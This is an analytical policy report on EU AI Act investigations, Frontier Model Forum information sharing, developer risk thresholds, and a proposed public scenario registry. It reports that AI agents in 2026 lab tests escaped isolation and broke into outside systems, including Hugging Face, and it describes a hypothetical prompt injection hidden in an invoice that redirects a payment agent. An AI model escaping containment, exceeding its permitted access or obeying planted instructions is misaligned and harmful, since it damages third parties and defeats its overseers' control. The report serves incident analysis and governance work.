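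The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It describes one set of questions about security, independent testing and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about training data and copyright.

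By the end of the summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said AI providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. The AI Office then asked both companies for information because it considered the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

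On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, stricter reporting rules would only partly help, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

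The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

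Any case would depend on how much of a company's own research the AI Act covers. The Act exempts some research and development, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether it applies to these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The drafters of the code clearly wanted developers to manage risks during development, but a voluntary code can't widen what the law covers. If the exemption covers these incidents, the Commission would have the least power over scenarios that begin inside the company, like the one with the password.

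The investigation could also test whether writing scenarios is useful. Officials could ask OpenAI and Anthropic for the loss-of-control and cyber scenarios they wrote before the summer, then compare those scenarios with what happened. The comparison should be fairly easy, because the code requires the incident reports to include the chain of events and an analysis of the causes.

If a company's scenarios included agents leaving a test environment, it foresaw the danger, and investigators should ask why its safeguards failed. If they didn't, investigators should ask who wrote the scenarios and what information those people lacked. One missing scenario wouldn't prove the process was poor, since nobody can list every way a model might misbehave, but several similar misses would be hard to excuse. According to KultureGeek, the Commission is already asking a similar question, how the companies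 have changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

### The complaints about burden and vagueness

When the Commission received the final code in July 2025, companies were already complaining that Europe's digital rules were too burdensome. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

SaferAI's work on cyberattacks, for which it wrote nine scenarios, gives a rough idea of how much effort detailed scenarios can take. If a developer wrote nine for each of the four specified risks and wanted 50 estimates per scenario, each expert would have to make 1,800 estimates (36 × 50). Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

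The code requires much less than that, however. A company can express its estimates in words, reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate and cover several models in one report. Small companies can provide less detail. The drafters also cut the safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version. The cost of writing a few dozen scenarios is probably not a serious obstacle for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

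The complaint about vagueness is more convincing. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which deals with who in a company is responsible for managing risk. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that part of the commitment most needs clarifying, and it includes a detailed checklist. Yet Measure 8.1 already runs to more than a page and describes arrangements that would satisfy it. The single sentence on scenarios gives developers far less guidance.

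The code may reward vague scenarios. A developer can skip some requirements, including giving outside evaluators access after release, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. One of the conditions is that the developer foresees no "materially different" scenario for the new model, which may be easier to claim when scenarios are vague.

Suppose the old model could only use servers that staff had set up, whereas the new one can rent its own. A developer with the five-step scenario would have to admit that step 4 is new, while one that had written only "the model evades oversight" could say that its scenario still fits. The vaguer scenario wouldn't be enough to avoid scrutiny, because the new model would also have to pass checks on its test scores and other known differences, but the more careful developer would still have more to explain.

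The drafters respond to critics on both sides that they had to balance clear commitments against the flexibility to keep up with a changing field. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs call for regular updates to the code and guidance from the AI Office. The need for flexibility is a good defence of leaving the method of calculation open, since any formula fixed in 2025 might already look crude.

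It is a weaker reason for not specifying what a scenario should contain. The AI Office could ask every developer to follow the outline that Touzet and colleagues recommend, which runs from the hazard to the final harm, and to include the resulting scenario in its model report. The password scenario follows that outline in about 100 words.

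## What AI developers share with one another and what they keep private

The European code gives developers no right to see a rival's scenarios, but six of the largest developers exchange some information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that began in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. Some developers also rehearse AI disasters in private. In 2026, models from four of the six members broke into other organisations' systems, so what the companies had described beforehand can be compared with what happened.

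### What members agreed to share

All the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities: weaknesses in a model, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safeguards).
- Threats: attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is responsible and how they go about it.
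- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

In the payment case, the model's developer could report the hidden instructions in the invoice as a vulnerability and the criminals who wrote them as a threat. The bank's weak duplicate filter doesn't fit any of the three categories, because it isn't part of the model. Other members would learn how the criminals fooled the agent, but not how the money then left the bank. The agreement is therefore better suited to sharing parts of a scenario than the whole chain from hazard to harm.

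Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, only members receive the shared information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including designing tests, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that learns what a rival's model can do may use that information to build a test for the same ability, but not to build a competing product. This rule would be hard to enforce, since engineers can't forget what they have read. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, says its writer couldn't find out how the Forum enforces the agreement, or whether it does, because the full text isn't public.

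Little is known about how members use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no count of exchanges and describes no specific case. The clearest example is from April, when Bloomberg reported that three members were sharing information about distillation, which threatens their profits as well as safety.

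The Forum wants to try sharing with other frontier developers and perhaps with governments. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that companies needed to know what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and when information they volunteer to an agency might become public (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. That may well be quicker, but he has a stake in the advice because he runs one of those channels.

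### From a scenario to a threshold

Outsiders mostly see the members' scenarios in another form, as thresholds in company safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these policies in late 2023, and all six members had one by June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains how developers get from one to the other. Applied to a much larger version of the payment case, the steps might be:

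1. Staff pick a severe outcome and work backwards, or start with something the model can do and ask how people might misuse it. Here they imagine criminals with little training who trick payment agents at hundreds of banks.
2. They divide the attack into tasks and look for the one that stops most criminals today. Suppose it is writing instructions that a well-protected agent will obey.
3. They set a capability threshold, which a model crosses if it enables untrained people to do that task reliably.
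4. They test the model on copies of the payment agents.
5. If the model crosses the threshold, they add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

This "if-then" structure lets a company commit to safeguards in advance without predicting when a dangerous model will arrive, and delay the expense until tests show that it needs them. Developers generally reserve these policies for harm on the scale of mass casualties or tens of billions of dollars. They also look for a credible path to the harm, a clear contribution from AI, and effects too fast or too permanent to deal with afterwards.

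The threshold in step 3 refers to one task and leaves out much of the scenario, including the banks, their filters and their lack of night staff. If the company chose the wrong task in step 2, perhaps because most criminals fail at getting the money out, a reader of the policy could not tell.

Some policies also contain the kind of "marginal-risk" clause that the AI Office wants to limit. As of June 2025, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another company released a similar model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, confirm that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI can't meet the last condition without knowing the rival's safeguards. The Forum suggests that developers share this information, publicly or privately.

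### One biological scenario, six definitions

The policies of Frontier Model Forum members agree most closely on biology. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that they describe slight variations on one scenario, in which AI helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use a biological threat. The table shows the definitions in force in May 2025, and developers may have changed some of the wording since.

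| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | "Material uplift" | Public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical education | "Significantly assist" | Online resources from 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Not stated in the threshold |
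| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Enough to carry out complex laboratory work "consistently" | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | Someone with few skills | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Current tools, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | Someone with a basic technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

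None of the companies defines "significant" or its equivalents numerically. In a hypothetical case, a beginner has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 4% with online resources from 2023, 10% with a rival's current model and 12% with a new model. The new model multiplies the chance by six, three or 1.2, depending on the baseline. Two companies could therefore both follow their policies even if one called this a grave danger and the other considered it barely worth mentioning.

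Comparing each new model with current models also hides gradual increases. If five successive models each multiply the chance by 1.2, it rises to about two and a half times its original level (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Comparing with a fixed year avoids this problem but becomes less informative as the rest of the world changes.

The Forum acknowledges that the vague wording makes companies hard to compare, and proposes that they agree on what "significant" means. It also points out that a model's advice may not be enough, because a beginner still needs a laboratory and materials. It therefore treats the threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards.

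The private agreement probably had little to do with the convergence, since Anthropic's definition dates from October 2024, five months before members signed. More likely, the companies read one another's published policies and consulted many of the same experts. Because the policies were public, outsiders could also see that the six companies agreed on the scenario but not on how much help was too much.

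### What companies rehearse in private

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI incident. According to the report, reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The attack might come from agents that escaped from a company's internal tests, or from a criminal who found a new use for a public model.

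A spokesperson for OpenAI told Axios that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through possible scenarios. The spokesperson said the scenarios were "not treated as inevitable" and were meant to prepare the company for a variety of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI has confirmed that it holds exercises, but not that any deal with political backlash. Anthropic's refusal isn't evidence either way. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* repeat the main claims, but both rely on Axios, which drew largely on unnamed insiders, many of whom expected a major incident within six to 12 months. Some security professionals are more sceptical. In Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, the technology chief of the security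 firm Expel calls a related warning, that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, "far-fetched".

According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. Companies have an obvious reason to keep such a strategy private. But a bank that depends on a payment agent needs to know how quickly the vendor can switch it off and whom to call at night. If companies answer those questions during the exercises, they could publish the answers without revealing their plans for Congress.

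### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

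The dates below come mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face, as reported in several accounts. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* sets out what OpenAI knew between 16 and 20 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers the public announcements, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes the earlier period.

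| Date in 2026 | Who knew or learned what | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the breach emerges in OpenAI's research environment | Nothing until 26 August |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detects and stops an attack, but doesn't know who is responsible | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI, unaware of its own role | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has informed law enforcement |
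| 19 July | OpenAI discovers an attack on its own systems and links it to its tests | Nothing new |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realises that both are investigating the same incident | Nothing new |
| 21 July | Law enforcement and the public learn who was responsible, if they hadn't already | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack |
| 26 August | Other developers can read a detailed account | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two research groups publish a review |

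Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI took about ten days to confirm its role to Hugging Face. OpenAI had not noticed what its own agents were doing, and no sharing agreement can make a company report something it doesn't know. Secrecy doesn't seem to explain the delay, because OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection.

Hugging Face and OpenAI were already in contact on 16 July. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that it had been running cyber tests with autonomous agents. If OpenAI's emergency plan had included a written scenario in which its own test agents attack another company, somebody might have checked the test records that day instead of finding the link four days later.

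Secrecy matters more before the attack. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour appeared more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw warning signs. If OpenAI had shared them in June, other developers could have looked for similar behaviour in their own tests. However, warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards, and OpenAI may not have understood what it was seeing.

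OpenAI could have shared this information through the Frontier Model Forum, which lists autonomy as a capability of concern. The latest update on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page dates from 12 May 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did. Hugging Face wasn't a member of the Forum and had no right to a warning, even if its members received one.

The outside review doesn't settle who knew what. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the early signs in May and June and the days from 16 to 21 July, when OpenAI worked out its role and decided whom to tell. Hugging Face can confirm some of the later dates, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what happened inside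 the company.

### Four developers and one testing company

The other breaches began at Irregular, a small Israeli company that tests the security of AI models. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems during its tests. Irregular now attributes all of these breaches to its test environment, which was connected to the internet although developers had told at least some of the models that they had no internet access or were in a simulation.

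Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reconstructs how the news came out. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report, describes who alerted whom.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew or learned what | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Anthropic finds signs of internet access in its records and alerts Irregular, which tells the developers affected | Nothing at first |
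| End of July | Anthropic knows of three breaches | Anthropic announces them |
| 4 August | OpenAI has traced its incidents to the test environment | OpenAI says Irregular's environment had allowed access to the internet |
| By 7 August | Meta has learned of its incident from Irregular and is investigating | Meta confirms that its model broke into an outside system |
| By 10 September | Anthropic has checked about 481 million transcripts | Four of Anthropic's evaluations turn out to be affected |
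| 18 September | Google has known since late July, by Irregular's account | Google confirms that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems |

Anthropic's discovery reached the other companies involved privately within days. Meta heard about its own incident from Irregular and might not have found it alone. All four developers belong to the Forum, but according to the published accounts, Irregular passed on the warning. The Forum's agreement may not have covered the incident, because a supplier's badly configured test environment is not obviously a flaw in a model.

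The public found out much later. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. Google's confirmation came about seven weeks after Anthropic's.

The delay also distorted readers' understanding of what had happened, because until September they couldn't tell how much of the problem came from a single supplier. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of four models would suggest a problem with the models, whereas one faulty test environment suggests poor management of a supplier. The supplier's mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, though, since the models did break into real systems once they had access.

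Irregular's chief executive said in November that the company had corrected the error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The correction would have protected Irregular's own clients, but not developers who made the same mistake with another tester. Irregular said in August that it was preparing a guide to isolating such tests safely, which could help those developers avoid the mistake without naming anyone.

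### Which scenarios came close

Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had given good reason to think AI could carry out such attacks. Five weeks before the attack, Meserole told Congress that frontier agents could perform complex cybersecurity tasks autonomously. He added that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks on which SaferAI based its risk models. But knowing that a model can attack a company is different from having a scenario in which it does so without being asked.

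Members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared both parts of that scenario. The Forum's report on cyber risks identifies two thresholds on which developers mostly agree: AI that significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out a whole attack on its own. The second closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did. But threat scenarios are about deliberate misuse, and nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face.

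The Forum's 2025 report on risk thresholds covers AI systems that act against human intentions, but describes them in general terms and as a separate category from cyberattacks. This separation could be dangerous because a team that thinks only about misuse might reduce a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack, and unintended behaviour would do the most damage while those safeguards are reduced.

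The thresholds also mainly concerned release. The Forum defines a dangerous capability as one that could enable extreme harm if a company deployed the model without more safeguards, but OpenAI's agents attacked during internal tests. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had a useful safeguard but had not applied it to the tests.

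Some older public scenarios were also close to what happened. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett suggested that companies prepare for a model that "escapes" onto the internet. That same year, GO-Science described agents that hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks, although its scenario was set in 2030 and had users of open-source models running the agents. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players didn't know who had attacked them, and neither did Hugging Face when it announced its attack. By October, according to Axios, the companies' private scenarios included a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test.

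### Candour or warning

The Forum's main argument for confidentiality is that people speak more openly when they don't expect punishment. In its 2026 brief, it distinguishes ongoing voluntary sharing from formal reports to an authority after a serious incident. It thinks near misses usually belong in voluntary channels. A company would probably tell a rival less about a near miss if doing so created a duty to report it to the government.

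The Forum's members would have to write those reports, so they benefit from this argument, but people outside the industry make it too. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia. Laseter wants policy to encourage rapid disclosure, and fears that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically leads to penalties or shutdowns. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced one bill that would give officials emergency powers over powerful AI systems and another that would require incident reports.

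His fear is reasonable, but it is about how governments respond to a report, not whether companies should make one. A law could require companies to give prompt warning and still treat a company that reported its own mistake more leniently than one that hid it.

Another argument for waiting is that early accounts are often wrong. Hugging Face had to correct its description of how long the attack lasted, which data the agents reached and which third parties were involved. These corrections matter, especially to people named by mistake. But Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks the company's first notice expressed the right level of certainty, and that the account changed because the evidence did. A company can publish early if it says clearly what it doesn't know yet.

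Security is a better reason to hold back details. The agents had used a previously unknown flaw, and publishing a full description before anyone had repaired it would have helped criminals. That justifies withholding the technical account for a while, but not withholding the fact that agents had escaped from a test. Another developer needs very little information to check whether its own test models can reach the internet.

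In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls on OpenAI to share far more than a brief warning, "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". A company that knows what to look for can search for it, as Anthropic did. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that all four affected evaluations came from the same outside partner. A developer that had never heard of the problem would have had no reason to search.

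Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, compares the problem to product recalls, where a manufacturer may know about a defect that customers and regulators can't see. A recall notice states which product is affected and what to do about it, without explaining how the factory works. The vendor in the payment case could similarly tell every bank to look for payments that its agent had sent twice, and leave out how the duplicates got past the filter.

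By this standard, OpenAI's announcement on 21 July was prompt and Google's in September was late, unless Google had undisclosed reasons for waiting. The signs in May are harder to judge, because nobody had yet been harmed and a public announcement might have seemed excessive. A confidential warning would have been more appropriate, but the Forum's channel reached only six companies. Hugging Face would have needed a channel with wider membership, which is one argument for a registry run by a public authority.

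## Proposals for a standing system run by a public authority

Hugging Face and OpenAI had been in touch for four days before OpenAI realised both were investigating the same attack. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies have concentrated on preventing harm and done little to plan a joint response for when prevention fails. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would collect emergency plans from companies and agencies and check whether they are compatible.

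### How the registry would work

Outsiders can read the thresholds that act as triggers in developers' safety policies, but they don't know how a company would decide what to do in a crisis once a threshold was crossed. Mengesha wants companies to share that reasoning beforehand. He also points to crises that fall between existing policies, such as a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in biology laboratories, or a model that copies itself out of a company's computers and then does nothing obviously dangerous.

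The registry would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel of technical experts, with rotating membership, chooses scenarios for a library. They cover technical failures, social and economic harm, security threats, and crises that combine these.
2. Frontier developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in a standard format. Each plan states what would make the organisation act, what it would do, and which people and money it has set aside.
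3. Registry staff record the date of each plan, compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements.
4. The organisations rehearse their plans in exercises. The panel uses what went wrong, in exercises and in real incidents, to update the library.

Many industries keep risk registers, which list known hazards with a rating and a response for each. Unlike these registers, Mengesha's registry would collect plans for failures that haven't happened yet.

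Mengesha borrows from three existing systems. In the United States, a lead agency for each critical sector brings together the companies that run it. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities rate incidents on a shared scale to avoid disputes over terms during an emergency. He accepts that AI is harder to deal with, because its harms don't fall into neat categories and governments may not have decades to learn from accidents.

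### Three plans that clash

Suppose the library contains a version of the payment case. On a Friday afternoon, hidden instructions in an invoice make the payment agent at two banks send money to criminals. The banks also use the agent to pay 400,000 people's wages, which are due at 20:00. Three organisations have filed these invented plans:

| Who files | If | Then | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's vendor | Two banks report suspicious payments within an hour | Switch the agent off at every bank and collect its logs | Six engineers and an outside security firm |
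| The cloud provider | Software on its servers sends money to a known criminal account | Cut those servers off from the network | An automatic system that acts within five minutes |
| The central bank | Two banks report suspicious payments | Keep the agent running, with human approval of each payment, until the wages have gone out | 20 staff, the vendor's logs and the same security firm |

Each plan is sensible on its own. But if the first payment reaches the criminals at 17:00, the cloud provider cuts off the servers by 17:05. The banks raise the alarm at 17:20, and the vendor's engineers can't reach the agent to collect its logs. At 17:30 the central bank asks the banks to keep the agent running, but it has already stopped. The security firm gets two urgent calls and has one team available, and at 20:00 the wages don't go out.

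Anyone who had read the three plans side by side could have predicted most of this. The vendor and the central bank want opposite things, both need logs that the cloud provider will make inaccessible, and both are relying on the same security firm. Nobody has promised to warn other banks or decided who may restart the agent.

The organisations could then agree that the vendor will block new invoices but let wages through, and that the cloud provider will leave one connection open. A drill would test the rest of the plan. If each of the central bank's 20 staff approved one payment every ten seconds, they would approve 21,600 in three hours, or about 5% of the wage payments. The central bank would have to let them approve payments in batches, and the panel could add this problem to the scenario.

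The comparison works only because the plans are specific. A filed promise from the vendor to "take appropriate action" would not have conflicted with anything.

### Rewards, penalties and access

Mengesha would encourage specific plans by rewarding organisations that file good ones. The rewards might include lighter regulation, time on publicly funded computers or eligibility for government contracts. Companies would also put up a bond or take out a form of insurance, and would lose the money if their own trigger occurred and they failed to act. The authority would keep updating each company's score and use it to decide how closely to audit the company and how much capital it must hold.

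The bond could backfire. A vendor afraid of losing it could change its trigger from "two banks report suspicious payments" to "we have confirmed an attack", and then delay the confirmation. The reviewers would have to give such a plan a lower score. The bond could also push a company to follow a bad plan. If the central bank asked the vendor to leave the agent running on the night, the vendor would need to know that it could agree without losing the bond.

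Mengesha suggests making the scenario library widely available and restricting the plans to the authority and "relevant actors". This division is sensible because the scenario reveals little that criminals could use, whereas they could learn from the cloud provider's plan that they have five minutes. The proposal doesn't specify whether a rival vendor counts as relevant. A rival may need to know that the agent will stop at every bank, because its own systems would get the extra work, but it doesn't need the engineers' names or the details of the monitoring.

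### What the experiments on cooperation support

Mengesha bases his case for the registry partly on experiments about climate change, citing a 2014 paper by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg. In such experiments, players contribute to a common fund, and everyone suffers if the total falls below a threshold. According to Mengesha, cooperation collapses when players are unsure where the threshold lies, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. He attributes this to their uncertainty about what the others will do. If he is right, companies that can see one another's plans should cooperate more.

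This explanation works in cases like the following invented game. Ten companies have $10 million each. If they spend $50 million on safety between them, they avoid a disaster that would cost each company $20 million. Suppose each plans to pay $5 million. A company that held back $1 million would cause the disaster and lose $20 million, so it has good reason to pay. But if it expects the others to pay nothing, it has no reason to pay, because its own $10 million can't reach the threshold. Seeing the other companies' plans would therefore help in this game.

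Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number of millions from $1 million to $100 million. Each extra $1 million contributed cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth $2 million to the ten companies together but only $200,000 to the company that pays, leaving it $800,000 worse off. Its loss is the same however much the others contribute, so showing the company their plans would not change its decision.

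The experiments therefore support the registry less than Mengesha suggests. Companies may be unsure both how much danger they are in and what others will do, and the filings reduce only the uncertainty about others. A bond could deal with the uncertainty about danger if holding back $1 million cost a company more than $800,000. In this game, transparency without legal commitments isn't enough to improve coordination a good deal, though Mengesha thinks it may be.

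Transparency is more likely to work in the payment case, because neither the vendor nor the cloud provider gains from the clash between their plans, and they will probably fix it once they know about it. The registry would be much less likely to persuade a developer to pause a profitable model for everyone else's benefit.

### Why companies would rather be vague

Mengesha acknowledges two obstacles. The company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so each company would like the others to do it. Companies also value ambiguity, because a precise trigger limits managers' choices and a company that has revealed what it would do has less bargaining power with regulators and rivals.

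Some organisations may file impressive plans that they have neither the staff nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha hopes that dated plans in a standard format will discourage empty promises, because everyone can see afterwards who broke them. But a plan for a rare crisis may go untested for years. Unannounced drills would be a better check, at least on whether an organisation has the staff it needs.

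False alarms are another problem. Suppose the vendor's monitor raises the alarm on 95% of days with a real attack and 1% of other days, and a real attack happens on one day in 1,000. In 1,000 days, the vendor can expect about ten false alarms and one real one. If it plans to switch the agent off each time, its managers will soon want a less sensitive trigger. They could instead wait for two monitors to agree. If the monitors erred independently, the vendor would get only about one false alarm in 10,000 days and still catch about 90% of attacks (0.95 × 0.95). Two monitors that use the same data would do much worse. Someone also has to keep paying for the monitors, and Mengesha warns that without steady funding such monitoring shrinks to an occasional check.

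He replies that people should compare the registry with the present situation, not with a perfect system. A basic version would need only a set of scenarios, some organisations willing to file, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises. It could begin in one country, in one industry or between two friendly governments, as long as the formats were compatible enough for separate registries to be joined later. Members of even a partial registry would know more about one another than they do now.

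This reply creates a problem that Mengesha doesn't fully address. The basic version lacks the bonds, audits and capital rules he needs to deal with free riding and insincere plans. The organisations willing to file without any reward or penalty are also likely to be the ones that already plan well.

The usefulness of a partial registry depends on which organisations are missing. In RAND's European exercises, a plan agreed with the maker of FlowGPT would have been little use once a competitor released an open-weight model. In the payment case, a central bank could probably bring together most of the important organisations within one country. A banking pilot therefore looks like a considerably stronger proposal than a general registry for frontier AI.

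Mengesha also argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later. That is true only if the imperfect one does no harm, and he acknowledges that filed plans could create false confidence. For example, the central bank might stop paying for a manual backup because the vendor had promised to restore service within an hour. If the vendor had never tried to do that, the country would be worse off than with no registry. His comparison with the International Health Regulations raises a similar concern, because countries' ability to respond still lags behind what they have formally agreed to do. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it is also evidence that governments can make commitments without acquiring the capacity to meet them.

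Finally, the panel would have considerable power, so companies might press it to leave out awkward scenarios, and officials might press it to add scenarios that enlarge their own role. Rotating the members and regularly reviewing the design, as Mengesha suggests, should help with both.

### Audited risk models

Mengesha's registry deals mainly with what happens after something has gone wrong. Touzet and colleagues describe a way to act earlier, based on a proposal by Campos and colleagues. Regulators would require audited risk modelling and check the results against a fixed limit before certifying a model for release. Touzet and colleagues present this as one workable option and leave the limit to policymakers. The European code already calls for the modelling but lets developers set their own limits.

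Touzet and colleagues looked at how five industries use risk modelling. They distinguish fixed tests, which a system either passes or fails, from estimates of how likely different accidents are.

| Industry | Fixed tests | Estimates of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A plant must withstand a list of severe accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe | Analysts may model thousands of accident sequences |
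| Civil aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Safety staff rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | A standard score rates how severe a software flaw is, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Some firms estimate their yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Banks must show that they would survive a crisis chosen by the supervisor | Banks estimate how much they could lose on all but the worst days |
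| Submarines | Engineers must prove that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Engineers use them mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

Touzet and colleagues note that regulators often make risk modelling compulsory, usually in line with international standards, and that all five industries combine fixed tests with estimates of likelihood. They think AI needs both as well. They argue that the probability of the most severe harms "must be zero", and they want more research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

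The demand for zero is stricter than the standards of the five industries in their survey. The strictest of these, the US Navy's submarine programme, aims for "maximum reasonable assurance". Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so a regulator who took the demand literally could not certify any model that might be capable of such harm.

The submarine programme is also an awkward precedent for the rest of the proposal. It doesn't accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. A system that compares a developer's estimate with a legal limit depends on that kind of evidence, and SaferAI's ranges were too wide for such a comparison. An auditor could usefully confirm that the developer had followed a sound method and left out no obvious scenario, but couldn't confirm that the final number was right.

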